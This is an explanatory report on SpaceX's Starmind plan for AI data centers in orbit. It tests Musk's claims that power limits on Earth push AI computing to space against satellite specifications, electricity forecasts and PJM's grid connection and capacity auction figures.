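# Musk's case that power limits on Earth push AI computing into orbit (2026)

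## What are the orbital data centers that Musk wants to build?

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, that runs AI computation in orbit and sends the results to Earth. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, wants to build up to one million of them. The planned constellation is called Starmind, and its first satellite design is AI1. Musk argues that the project is needed because electricity supply on Earth cannot keep up with demand from AI.

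### Computing measured in watts

A data center is a secure building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers. AI data centers differ from older ones mainly in their chips. An ordinary processor handles tasks one at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many calculations at once, as large AI models require. One large site, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, will cover 4 million square feet in nine buildings, according to Astronomy's *Musk sets sights on data center megaconstellation, but is it possible?* (2026).

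The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of GPUs build a model by adjusting its internal numbers over weeks or months. They need very fast connections to one another because each adjustment depends on the work of all of them. In inference, a comparatively small group of GPUs uses the finished model to answer a question, independently of other questions. A satellite can do this on its own much more easily than it can join thousands of others in a training run. SpaceX also expects training to take a shrinking share of its computing. On the 4 August earnings call (transcript in SpaceX 2026), Musk guessed that about 10 percent would go to training the company's own model, Grok, and the rest to inference or to paying customers.

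The industry measures AI computing by compute power, meaning the electrical power that the computers draw. Companies sometimes count chips instead, but chips differ too much from one generation to the next for a count to mean much. The Decoder, for example, puts the current and planned machines at SpaceX's Colossus sites, its data centers on the ground, at about 540,000 GPUs of three different types. Power is a common unit for all of them, and a practical one, because operators must supply every watt a chip draws and then remove it as heat. SpaceX reported 1.4 gigawatts (billion watts) of "nameplate" compute at the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier. Nameplate means the rated maximum, which the machines do not draw all the time.

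Gigawatts measure how much power a data center uses, but not how much computing it does. Newer chips do more with each watt, so a gigawatt of 2026 hardware can do much more computing than a gigawatt of 2023 hardware. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, argues in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* that performance per watt is the measure that counts.

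Power is the rate at which energy is used. A data center that draws 1 gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours of energy, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. US data centers used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 4 percent of the national total of 4,405, according to the figures in Astronomy. Dividing these totals by 8.76 gives an average draw of about 21 gigawatts for the data centers and about 500 gigawatts, or half a terawatt, for the whole country.

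### From the filing to the choice of chips

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellite communications, for permission to launch up to one million satellites. About 14,000 active satellites were then in orbit, and SpaceX operated between 9,300 and 9,600 of them, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX plans to launch one million satellites*. The company gave few details about the new satellites, such as their size or cost, but said they would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers. In a passage quoted by Scientific American, it predicted that orbit would become the cheapest place to run AI within a few years. The FCC opened the request to public comment on 4 February and granted it in November, as Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

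Three days after the filing, on 2 February, Musk announced that SpaceX was taking over xAI, the AI company he had founded to make the chatbot Grok. The deal was mostly in stock, and The Decoder gives the valuations as $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. The takeover gave SpaceX, which makes rockets and satellites, an AI developer with large data centers on the ground, so SpaceX could be its own customer for computing in orbit.

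The public first saw a real design on 8 June, when Musk and Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, presented the AI1 satellite in a 30-minute video. Musk compared its computers to a single rack (a cabinet of linked machines) of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which draws around 140 kilowatts on the ground. Tom's Hardware called the timing "no accident" because SpaceX was three days from pricing its first public sale of shares, at a target valuation near $1.75 trillion. Trading began on 12 June, and the sale raised about $85.7 billion after costs. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) describes SpaceX as having staked most of its future value on orbital data centers, ahead of rockets and spacecraft. The June numbers were thus part of an investor pitch as well as an engineering disclosure, and SpaceX revised them within six weeks.

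After the listing, *Another 'Star' is born* (Wall, 2026) reported on 25 June that SpaceX would call the constellation Starmind. A website with more specifications followed in July.

SpaceX had presented AI1 as open to processors from any supplier, and it plans to build its own chip factory, Terafab, with Tesla, Musk's car company. But on 4 August it announced that AI1 would carry Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and Vera processors, and on the earnings call that day Musk said that SpaceX would build exclusively on Nvidia from now on. He described the satellite as "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 computer". The NVL72 is a rack in which 72 GPUs work as one machine. He also expects to install the simplified satellite version in data centers on the ground, where he thinks it will cost less than the normal rack. If the same computer can go in either place, any advantage of orbit has to come from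 power, cooling and the speed of building rather than from the chips.

### The AI1 satellite

AI1 is 20 meters tall and has a 70-meter wingspan when fully unfolded, according to SpaceX's *Starmind* page. By October, the stated wingspan had increased to more than 75 meters.

The solar wings account for most of that span. Sunlight just above Earth's atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square meter. If panels convert a quarter of it, as Marcy (2026) assumes in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, each square meter yields about 340 watts, and a 250-kilowatt array needs roughly 735 square meters, seven times the panel area of a present-day Starlink satellite. The wings can generate power almost continuously in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. The plane of this orbit faces the Sun and turns about one degree a day to keep facing it as Earth moves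 around the Sun. Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* puts the share of time in sunlight at 98 percent.

Each satellite carries one NVL72 rack's worth of computers between its wings. Musk said in July that GPUs running inference around the clock average about two-thirds of their peak power draw, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026). AI1 therefore carries batteries for the peaks, so its solar array does not have to be large enough to meet them alone.

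Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, and in a vacuum there is no air or water to carry it off. AI1 pumps liquid from the computers through a radiator, a panel that emits the heat as infrared radiation. The July specifications in Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* list a 110-square-meter radiator with redundant pumped loops in case one fails and shielding against micrometeoroids and debris. In August, Engadget gave the area as 1,700 square feet (158 square meters). The two figures probably describe successive versions of the satellite, since the August radiator is about 44 percent larger and the average compute power reported with it is 46 percent higher.

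The laser links are the last main part. AI1 satellites use them to exchange data with one another and to send finished results to the Starlink constellation, which flies lower and relays the results to the ground. This arrangement suits inference well because a language model's answer contains very little data compared with the computation needed to produce it.

Reported power figures for AI1 vary with the date of the source. On its page, SpaceX gives the June figures and says it favors no chip supplier, a statement the Nvidia decision has made outdated. Later figures come from Musk's posts and press reports, most recently Jin (2026), *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, in Russian.

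| Date in 2026 | Average compute power | Peak compute power | Solar array | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 120 kW | 150 kW | – | SpaceX |
| 16 July | about 160 kW | about 250 kW, with batteries | – | Basenor |
| August | up to 175 kW | – | 210 kW | Engadget |
| 2 October | – | – | over 250 kW | Jin |

In July, SpaceX raised both of the June figures so that the satellite could hold a full rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. The new peak of about 250 kilowatts looks fairly reliable. Basenor, which reports it, is the news blog of a Tesla accessories shop, but the broker XTB gives the same peak in its account of the August announcement. The average is less certain. Jin puts it between 160 and 210 kilowatts, and an array of more than 250 kilowatts could in principle sustain the upper end. For rough calculations, 160 to 175 kilowatts is reasonable.

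SpaceX also lists AI1's "vehicle efficiency" as 70 kilowatts per ton. This may be the most important number, because it determines how much computing a rocket can carry per ton of payload. It implies that the satellite weighs about 2.1 tons if it refers to the original peak of 150 kilowatts, or 1.7 tons if it refers to the average. However, the ratio is for the June design. At the same ratio, a satellite with a 250-kilowatt peak would weigh about 3.6 tons, but it is unclear whether the larger array, radiator and batteries have changed the ratio.

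### The size of the whole

SpaceX has chosen to spread the computing over many satellites, each about as powerful as one rack, rather than build the single enormous station people often picture. Marcy calculates that a 5-gigawatt structure would need a solar array about 4 kilometers on each side. With SpaceX's design, total capacity depends on how many satellites it can make and launch. At 160 kilowatts apiece, 8,750 AI1 satellites would match the 1.4 gigawatts that SpaceX already had on the ground in June. That is nearly as many as the 9,600 Starlink broadband satellites it had in orbit then, after years of launches.

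Ars Technica puts the power of the full million satellites at 120 gigawatts, using the June average. The July average raises that to 160 gigawatts, or nearly a third of all the electricity the United States uses. SpaceX's target is 1 terawatt in orbit, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026), which would take more than six million AI1 satellites. The FCC filing, as Marcy summarizes it, specifies 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity per year, which would mean launching about 625,000 AI1 satellites annually. These larger goals would require either much more powerful successors to AI1 or a constellation several times the size of the one in the filing.

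Other companies also plan to build data centers in orbit. Google's Project Suncatcher would put the company's AI chips on groups of satellites, and the first launches could come in 2027. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, has applied to the FCC for 51,600 data-center satellites, and the startup Starcloud has applied for up to 88,000. In November 2025, Starcloud launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite with one Nvidia H100 GPU aboard, and Astronomy reports that the satellite trained a small language model in orbit.

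## What does Musk say about the limits of power on Earth?

Musk and SpaceX combine four separate claims in their argument about power on Earth. Earth may have a physical limit on the energy it can supply. Power plants and grid connections may take too long to build. Permits and public opposition may keep builders off suitable land. Orbit may also become the cheaper place to run AI, regardless of any limits on Earth. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

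### What Musk and SpaceX have said

Musk began making the case in autumn 2025, partly in posts on X. In one, he wrote that Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, should be able to lift about 300 gigawatts of solar-powered AI satellites into orbit each year, as Bose reports in *Elon Musk Has An Out-Of-The-World Solution For Solving AI Power Crisis*. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called AI in space a "no-brainer" that was two to three years away, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. He repeated the time frame on 2 February, the day he announced the xAI takeover, and predicted that orbital data centers would be more cost-effective than those on the ground, according to *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026).

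He argued the point at most length on 5 February, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe. Patel, who published the transcript as *Elon Musk*, began by objecting that energy is only 10 to 15 percent of the total cost of owning a data center, and that most of the rest is chips, which nobody could easily repair in orbit. He asked why anyone would make the larger cost worse to save on the smaller one. Musk answered that the problem was the availability of energy. He said chip output was growing exponentially while electricity output outside China was nearly flat, so owners would end up with chips they could not turn on.

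"You're power constrained on Earth," Musk told an audience in March, adding that it is always sunny in space, according to Michigan Public's *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (2026). SpaceX then put the argument into its prospectus, the document that US law requires a company to give investors before it sells shares to the public. In the 1 June version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX wrote that data center construction was "significantly outpacing electricity generation". On its Starmind page, the company calls satellites the "fastest way to scale" because electricity is increasingly hard to find on Earth.

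Two other SpaceX executives discussed the plan in September. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, told a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September that SpaceX aimed to have 5 to 10 gigawatts of data centers on the ground by 2027 and to expand further in 2028 as the orbital plan took shape, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026). Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, discussed "supercomputers" in orbit on the All-In podcast and cited the price of real estate and regulatory hurdles on the ground, according to a forum user's summary of 14 September, *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review* (SmokingJoe, 2026). Musk joined later and discussed AI risk, chip production and Starship, according to the same summary.

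In a post on 31 August, before that podcast, Musk ridiculed people who call orbital AI impossible because of cooling, as quoted in Benzinga's *SPCX CEO Elon Musk Mocks AI-in-Space Critics* (2026). After the podcast, on 6 November, he returned to electricity when he spoke by video to an investment conference in New York held by the fund manager Baron Capital. He said the industry could not add computing at 200 gigawatts a year, let alone a terawatt, without going to space, because "there just isn't enough power on the ground", as Rogers (2026) reports in *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference*.

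| Statement | Physical limit | Slow construction | Permits and opposition | Lower cost in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, late 2025 | Not the reason | – | – | Yes |
| Musk, 5 February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Musk, March | – | Yes | – | Yes, once launch is cheap |
| SpaceX prospectus, 1 June | Yes | Yes | – | Implied |
| Starmind page, summer | – | Yes | Land only | Yes |
| Shotwell, September | – | – | Yes | Real estate only |
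| Musk, 6 November | – | Yes | In passing | Yes, once launch is cheap |

### A physical limit

"You can't scale very much on Earth," Musk told Patel, judging scale by the Sun's total output. He said Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a civilization that wanted even a millionth of it would have to collect it in space. That follows from his numbers, since a millionth of the Sun's output is 2,000 times what reaches Earth. In the prospectus, SpaceX sets a still larger goal, "Kardashev Type II status", which it defines as harnessing the full energy output of the local star. SpaceX concludes that the Sun is "the only truly scalable solution" to energy constraints on Earth.

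Patel pointed out to Musk that none of this affects the next terawatt. A solar panel on the ground has a capacity factor of perhaps 25 percent, meaning its output averages a quarter of its maximum. One terawatt of steady power would therefore take 4 terawatts of panels, which Patel estimated would cover about 1 percent of the land area of the United States. Musk did not dispute the area but replied that no one could get the permits.

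Musk has also explicitly rejected the strongest version of the argument, that AI will move to orbit because Earth will run out of energy. Bose quotes his late-2025 estimate that AI in space would be overwhelmingly more cost-effective than AI on the ground "long before you exhaust potential energy sources on Earth". On that view, companies will move to orbit while Earth still has plenty of unused energy.

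The physical claim is the easiest of the four to check, because checking it requires no forecast of politics or prices. An engineer can add up the land, sunlight, fuel and waste heat for any given amount of computing. If Earth can support a terawatt of computing, the claim is false at that scale, even though it is true at a millionth of the Sun's power output.

### Slow construction

Much of what Musk said about power in the February interview concerned how long it takes to build things. He said a utility spends a year just studying a large new connection. A company can avoid that wait by building its own power plant beside the data center, as xAI did for Colossus 2, but then it needs turbines, and Musk said the makers had sold out through 2030. He blamed the shortage on the turbines' blades and vanes, which he said only three companies in the world cast. According to him, a buyer can get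 every other part 12 to 18 months sooner. He also said solar power would have been easier for Colossus, except that US tariffs on imported panels are several hundred percent and domestic production is "pitiful".

He also argued that outsiders underestimate how much generation a data center needs. Cooling on the hottest hour of the year adds 40 percent to the load in Memphis, and the spare capacity needed to service the generators adds another 20 to 25 percent to that total. Together, these make the power plant about 70 percent larger than the electronics alone would require. Musk's rule of thumb was a gigawatt of generation for every 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 3 kilowatts per chip.

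In the prospectus, SpaceX supports the claim with national statistics. US electricity generation grew by 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, when China's grew about twice as fast. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because power plants generate roughly what customers use. Americans' electricity use barely grew in those first 15 years, so the flat output does not show that the industry was unable to supply more. Growth picked up when data centers began to need more power. SpaceX's listed sources include a US Energy Information Administration article titled "U.S. Electricity Generation in 2025 Hit a Record, Again". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, calls flat output a policy choice that the country could reverse, and blames both regulation and economics for it. China's faster growth also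 suggests that the US has not reached a limit set by nature.

Still, growth of 3 percent a year could be too slow, depending on how much computing is added. The United States uses half a terawatt on average, so 3 percent is about 15 gigawatts of extra average output a year, for all uses. Musk's 200 gigawatts a year is 13 times that. At that scale, he is very likely right that construction on the ground could not keep up at anything like its recent pace. But Patel put all the AI computing in the world at only 20 to 25 gigawatts in February. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Benzinga cites, estimates that data centers of all kinds could use 11.8 percent of US electricity by 2030, or roughly 60 gigawatts at the 2024 national total. Musk wants to add more than three times that every year. His claim is therefore strong if computing grows as fast as SpaceX wants, but much less certain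 if it grows as forecasters expect.

Musk also predicted to Patel that toward the end of 2026, chip output would exceed the industry's ability to turn chips on. He was right if new chips are sitting in warehouses without power, and wrong, at least about the date, if operators are switching them on about as fast as they arrive. SpaceX's own plans fit poorly with the prediction. To go from 1.4 gigawatts in June 2026 to Johnsen's figure of 5 to 10 by 2027, SpaceX would have to multiply its computing on the ground by between 3.6 and 7 in the period when Musk expected power to be scarcest.

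### Permits and opposition

When Patel proposed solar farms in Nevada, Musk told him to try getting the permits. Patel then suggested that space was really a way around regulation. Musk did not quite accept that and said only that scaling is harder on the ground.

Musk's own example is Colossus 2. xAI ran into permit trouble in Tennessee, so it built the power plant across the state line in Mississippi and ran high-voltage lines a few miles back. Musk described this as a hardship, one of several "miracles in series" behind the company's first gigawatt, but moving the power plant a short distance was enough for the project to go ahead.

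Other people make the claim more directly. An analyst quoted in *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* says political backlash is making it harder to get approval for new data centers in many communities. Shotwell made a similar point in September, and Musk joked to the Baron audience about the "pitchfork level" that data centers face.

Testing this claim requires counting the gigawatts that never get built anywhere, not just the canceled projects, because developers often have other sites in mind. If most rejected projects reappear in another county or state within a year, opposition adds delay and expense but does not cap the total. The claim is right if most of them disappear and the places developers turn to next start rejecting projects too.

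Computing in orbit also needs permission. SpaceX waited from 30 January until November for the FCC to approve Starmind. But that one approval covers up to a million satellites, while a company building on the same scale on the ground would need approval from many local authorities. This is an advantage for orbit, though it matters most at a scale SpaceX is years from reaching.

### Lower cost in orbit

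Musk told Patel that space would be "the most economically compelling place to put AI" within 36 months, and probably closer to 30. Counting from February 2026, that means between August 2028 and February 2029.

The forecast starts from the greater output of solar panels in orbit, where there is no night, bad weather or change of season. There is also no atmosphere, which Musk said reduces the energy a panel receives on the ground by about 30 percent. In total, he said, the same panel produces five times as much power in orbit. In the prospectus, SpaceX also claims more than five times the energy per unit of area. Musk then doubled the figure, saying solar power in orbit is ten times cheaper because a satellite in constant sunlight does not need batteries to last the night. He added that cells for space should cost less to make, since they need little glass and no heavy frame to withstand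 the weather.

All of this depends on the cost of getting to orbit. In March, Musk said AI in space would make sense "as soon as the cost to orbit drops to a low number", Griessel reports. In November, he repeated the condition and said Starship would cut the cost by a factor of 100 or more. SpaceX's prospectus has a similar target with a clearer baseline, at least 99 percent below the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which comes to $185 or less. But the first version of the company's Falcon 9 rocket had already cut the cost to about $2,700 in 2010, so the remaining cut is closer to a factor of 15.

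The cost claim does not depend on a power shortage. If orbit were cheaper, companies would move there even from a country with electricity to spare. The forecast fails if computing in early 2029 still costs more in orbit than in a data center on the ground, including whatever the data center's operator spends on scarce power, however crowded the grid is. Musk's own figures are a reason to doubt the forecast. He said solar cells were already "farcically cheap" in China, at 25 to 30 cents per watt, and making them ten times cheaper would save little if, as Patel said, most of the money goes on chips.

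### What "data demands" means

SpaceX said in its FCC application that the constellation's purpose was to accommodate "the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI", Fortune (2026) reported on 1 February. "Data demands" could mean the amount of computing AI requires or the traffic it sends over networks. The FCC licenses satellite communications, so it would naturally think of traffic, but only computing has much to do with electricity on Earth.

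Sending a written answer is easy compared with producing it. A 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes. According to the prospectus, SpaceX is designing its next Starlink satellite to send one terabit per second to the ground. At that rate, one satellite could deliver about 20 million such answers every second, though video requires much more data. Moving the computers to orbit does not reduce traffic, because users on the ground still have to send their questions up and receive the results. The phrase "data demands" therefore supports the power argument only if it means computing, for which the relevant unit is watts.

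### Why a shortage on Earth is not enough

A shortage of electricity on Earth favors orbit only if SpaceX can deliver computing there sooner or more cheaply than someone else can add it on the ground. When the grid is full, builders on the ground can use their own turbines, or solar panels with batteries. These cost more than grid power, but going by Patel's figures, AI companies can probably afford them. If energy is 10 to 15 percent of the total cost, doubling its price raises the total by the same percentage, and tripling it raises the total by 20 to 30 percent. A company with billions of dollars' worth of idle chips might well pay that. Its willingness to pay also gives manufacturers of power equipment a reason to expand, which tends to partly ease the shortage.

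Patel made a version of this point when he said that companies that build turbines can build more of them. Musk told him to try it and see. Later in the interview, Collison asked why chip and turbine makers were expanding so slowly. Musk defended their caution, using computer memory as an example. He said people who have been through ten cycles of boom and bust are afraid of being caught by the next one. That explains the delay, but the reason for caution weakens as orders keep coming. Musk also expected SpaceX and Tesla to start making turbine blades and vanes, which would ease the shortage on Earth.

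Computing in orbit has bottlenecks too. On the Starmind page, SpaceX lists mass to orbit and AI chips among its limiting factors. Patel estimated that putting 100 gigawatts of computing into orbit each year would take about 10,000 Starship launches, or more than one an hour, and Musk agreed. By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had made about 650 orbital launches in total. Experts told Fortune (2026), in an article of 19 February, that they thought orbital computing at a meaningful scale was decades away, citing launch logistics, power generation, heat and cost. They spoke before SpaceX published a design, but the launch problem has not changed much since.

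Tesla and SpaceX are working toward making 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year. On the ground, at a capacity factor of 25 percent, one year's production would supply 25 gigawatts on average, more than all US data centers drew in 2024. Musk estimates that the same cells would supply five times as much in orbit. The cells are therefore better used in orbit if they are scarce, but on the ground if rockets are scarce and builders can get land, batteries and permits.

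Chips give neither Earth nor orbit an advantage, since SpaceX plans to use the same computer in both. Near the end of the interview, Musk said the limiting factor would be electricity over the next year and chips over three to four years, which means 2029 or 2030. In November he said that Starmind would reach "very, very large volume" in 2029. So by his account, chips may be limiting AI everywhere just as orbital capacity becomes large. Perhaps he assumes that moving computing to orbit will have solved the electricity problem by then. If builders on the ground solve it first, only his cost claim would still justify the move.

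### What SpaceX has to gain

SpaceX benefits if investors and customers believe that Earth is short of power. According to the prospectus, it has launched more than 80 percent of the mass sent to orbit worldwide each year since 2023, so it could earn money from other companies' orbital data centers as well as its own. Its AI business also needs a lot of capital. In the first quarter of 2026, that business lost $2.5 billion from operations on revenue of $818 million. It also invested $7.7 billion, out of a total of $10.1 billion across the company's three divisions. When Collison asked in February about a possible share sale, Musk said he had to be careful about discussing companies that might go public, but guessed that public markets might hold 100 times more capital than private ones.

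The prospectus presents the power shortage under the heading "Why This Matters Now", as part of the case for the company. Some of the supporting material comes from people with the same interest. One listed source, for example, is an article in favor of orbital data centers by Philip Johnston, the chief executive of Starcloud. These interests don't make the argument wrong. SpaceX also runs one of the largest AI sites on the ground, and Musk's complaints about turbines and permits come from building it.

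SpaceX was more guarded about whether the plan would work. An earlier draft of the prospectus warned that orbital AI computing relied on "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, and disclosure protects them if investors later sue, so a company has good reason to mention every way a project might fail. The Next Web therefore reads too much into the warning when it presents it as a contradiction of what Musk said at Davos.

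SpaceX and Musk have given different dates for the first deployments. On the Starmind page, SpaceX says production and deployment could start in late 2027, and in November Musk guessed that the first launches would come in the third quarter of that year. But in the June prospectus, the company said only that it expected to begin deploying the satellites "as early as 2028". Musk forecast in February that orbit could already be the cheapest place to run AI in that same year.

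## Why did data centers in 2026 have to wait for electricity?

Data centers had to wait mainly because regional grids had little spare generating capacity at peak demand, and because a large new connection takes years to study and build. Musk was therefore partly right that builders on Earth add power too slowly. But the 2026 evidence comes from a country adding computing at a small fraction of the 200 gigawatts a year he has in mind.

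### How much electricity data centers need

The most detailed US forecast comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 and will use 649 in 2030. That would raise their average draw from 22 gigawatts to 74. The 11.8 percent share that Benzinga cites comes from the 2030 figure. That share comes to more than 60 gigawatts because total US electricity use should also grow by then.

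To make the forecast, Smith and colleagues counted the servers that manufacturers have shipped or expect to ship, multiplied that number by the average power a server draws, and added the power used for storage, networking and cooling. They compared the result with forecasts from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, and from EPRI, a research institute for the power industry.

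| Forecast for US data centers in 2030 | Energy (terawatt-hours) | Average draw (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, central case | 649 | 74 |
| Smith and colleagues, full range | 521–843 | 59–96 |
| EPRI, 2026 | about 390–800 | 45–91 |
| IEA, 2025 | about 430 | 49 |

Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about the chips. In the newest market data that Smith and colleagues bought, analysts had cut their forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, yet they expected more revenue because buyers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips. Researchers also don't know how heavily the chips will be used. In the central case, servers doing inference use 20 percent of their computing capability on average in 2030 and draw 20 percent of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30 percent adds 133 terawatt-hours, more than any other single change the researchers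 tried. Musk estimates that GPUs running inference around the clock average two-thirds of their peak power, which suggests that SpaceX, at least, expects to use its chips more heavily than the central case assumes.

Forecasters also differ on whether to allow for shortages. Smith and colleagues leave out grid limits, so their figure is what the chips would use if all of them could get power. The IEA, by contrast, keeps its central outlook to 2030 close to its 2025 outlook in its June slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), because bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains are holding back construction. Some of the gap between 430 and 649 terawatt-hours may therefore be demand that shortages would delay, though the lower figure also rests on older chip data.

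Data centers worldwide used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The trade publication Enlit reports that the agency puts their total use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and forecasts 950 in 2030. If the Berkeley forecast is right, the United States alone would use more than two-thirds of that 2030 total, so at least one of the two forecasts is probably wrong by a wide margin.

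The IEA expects US electricity demand to grow by nearly 2 percent a year through 2030, with about half of the increase coming from data centers, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centers would therefore add roughly 5 gigawatts of average demand each year. The central case from Smith and colleagues implies almost 9 gigawatts a year, and the top of their range implies about 12. Musk's figure of 200 gigawatts a year is 16 times that upper estimate.

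### Requests that never become data centers

Utilities have received requests for far more power than data centers are likely to use. A developer that does not know which utility can serve it soonest may apply to several and build at only one site. Other developers apply before they have land, financing or a customer. Each request looks like a complete project to the utility that receives it, so the total counts some data centers several times and includes others that nobody will build.

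Even honest developers request more power than their data centers will consume, because they ask for the most a site might draw, plus a margin for backup equipment and maintenance. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half of the connection capacity they hold. On that assumption, the projected average draw of 74 gigawatts in 2030 would require 148 gigawatts of connections, which would mean adding about 17 gigawatts a year from 2024.

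PJM, the largest US grid operator, covers 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, including the data-center cluster in northern Virginia. It has no interconnection queue for large users, so no single list shows how many gigawatts are waiting. PJM collects utilities' estimates of large users' demand once a year. Twelve utilities presented theirs on 29 September, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). PJM now requires utilities to ask customers whether they have applied elsewhere for the same project. For the first years of the forecast, it looks for firm commitments, such as a contract for service or construction, and it treats later projects as less certain. It has also hired a consultant to study whether shortages of power and materials will hold data centers back.

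The screening matters because PJM uses the forecast to decide how much generating capacity to try to buy. If the forecast includes data centers that never open, other customers pay for power plants they do not need, and if it leaves out real ones, the region runs short of power. In its annual report for 2025, PJM put the growth in data-center demand between 2025 and 2030 at up to about 30 gigawatts and stressed the need to avoid double-counting.

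### How a data center gets connected

A developer that wants to connect a 500-megawatt data center in PJM's territory applies to the local utility, stating the location, the maximum draw and when it needs each block of power. The utility usually asks for a deposit.

Engineers then add the data center to a computer model of the grid. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, first with everything working and then with one major component out of service. They also check that voltages stay within limits and that circuit breakers could interrupt a fault. If another large project nearby drops out or changes size, they may have to repeat some of this work. A speculative project can therefore delay serious ones even if it is never built.

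PJM currently takes about two years to study new power plants and transmission service for large users, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Musk told Patel that a utility takes a year to study a large connection. The figures are compatible because the steps and organizations differ from place to place.

The studies produce a list of upgrades. A data center of this size normally needs its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage from the transmission lines, and it may also need new lines or larger equipment many miles away. Once the developer and the utility agree on who pays, the utility orders the equipment, gets permits for any new line and starts building. This part has no standard length. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, lets large users take conditional service,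 meaning that it can cut their supply when the grid is short. They can take this service for up to seven years, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, which suggests that upgrades usually take longer than a year or two.

Finally, the utility energizes the site, often in stages as the buildings fill with computers. It must first test the protective equipment, because a large data center can disturb the grid by disconnecting suddenly. On 22 July, nearly 3.9 gigawatts of data centers in PJM's region switched to their own generators after a routine fault on a transmission line, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). It was the largest such event in PJM's history. Operators kept the grid stable, but in November PJM proposed rules that would require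 data centers to stay connected through minor disturbances.

### Why the busiest hours set the limit

A grid stores very little electricity compared with what its customers use, so power plants have to match demand from moment to moment. An operator must plan for the highest demand of the year, usually on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning, and keep a reserve in case plants break down. During most other hours, some plants run below full output or not at all.

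The 500-megawatt data center would use at most 4.4 terawatt-hours a year. PJM's existing plants could easily produce that much extra energy if the timing did not matter, but the data center also runs during the peak hour, when the plants are already busy. PJM aims for about 20 percent more installed capacity than its forecast peak, so it would want another 600 megawatts of power plants for this data center. A data center that agreed to cut its draw during the few peak hours (a "flexible load") would need much less new generation.

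Power plants also differ in how much they can supply when demand peaks. Solar panels produce nothing on a winter morning before sunrise, and extreme cold can interrupt the gas supply to a gas plant. PJM therefore gives each plant an accredited capacity, which is its maximum output reduced to reflect how reliably it performs when the grid is most at risk. The region has about 202 gigawatts of supply at full rated output, but PJM has secured only 149 gigawatts of accredited capacity for the year starting in June 2028. Solar provides 1 percent of that and natural gas 46 percent.

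Musk told investors in November that there was not enough power on the ground. That was close to true of PJM's peak hours, but it would be wrong as a claim about energy over the whole year.

### PJM's auctions

PJM pays power-plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year. It sets the price in an auction. In July 2026, for the second time in a row, the auction failed to attract enough capacity, as PJM (2026) announced in a news release. PJM had never had a shortfall across its whole region before those two auctions. The release and a report in Utility Dive, a trade publication, give these figures:

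| | December 2025 auction | July 2026 auction |
|---|---|---|
| Year covered | June 2027–May 2028 | June 2028–May 2029 |
| Price per megawatt per day | $333.44 | $325 |
| Accredited capacity bought | 134,585 MW | 138,318 MW |
| New plants and upgrades to old ones | 774 MW | 525 MW |
| Shortfall | about 6,500 MW | 6,831 MW |

The July shortfall means that PJM missed its standard of no more than one supply shortage in ten years. It does not mean that PJM expects blackouts in 2028, but with a reserve of 14.7 percent for the year, PJM will have less to fall back on when plants fail in extreme weather. It therefore has good reason to be careful about promising round-the-clock power to new data centers.

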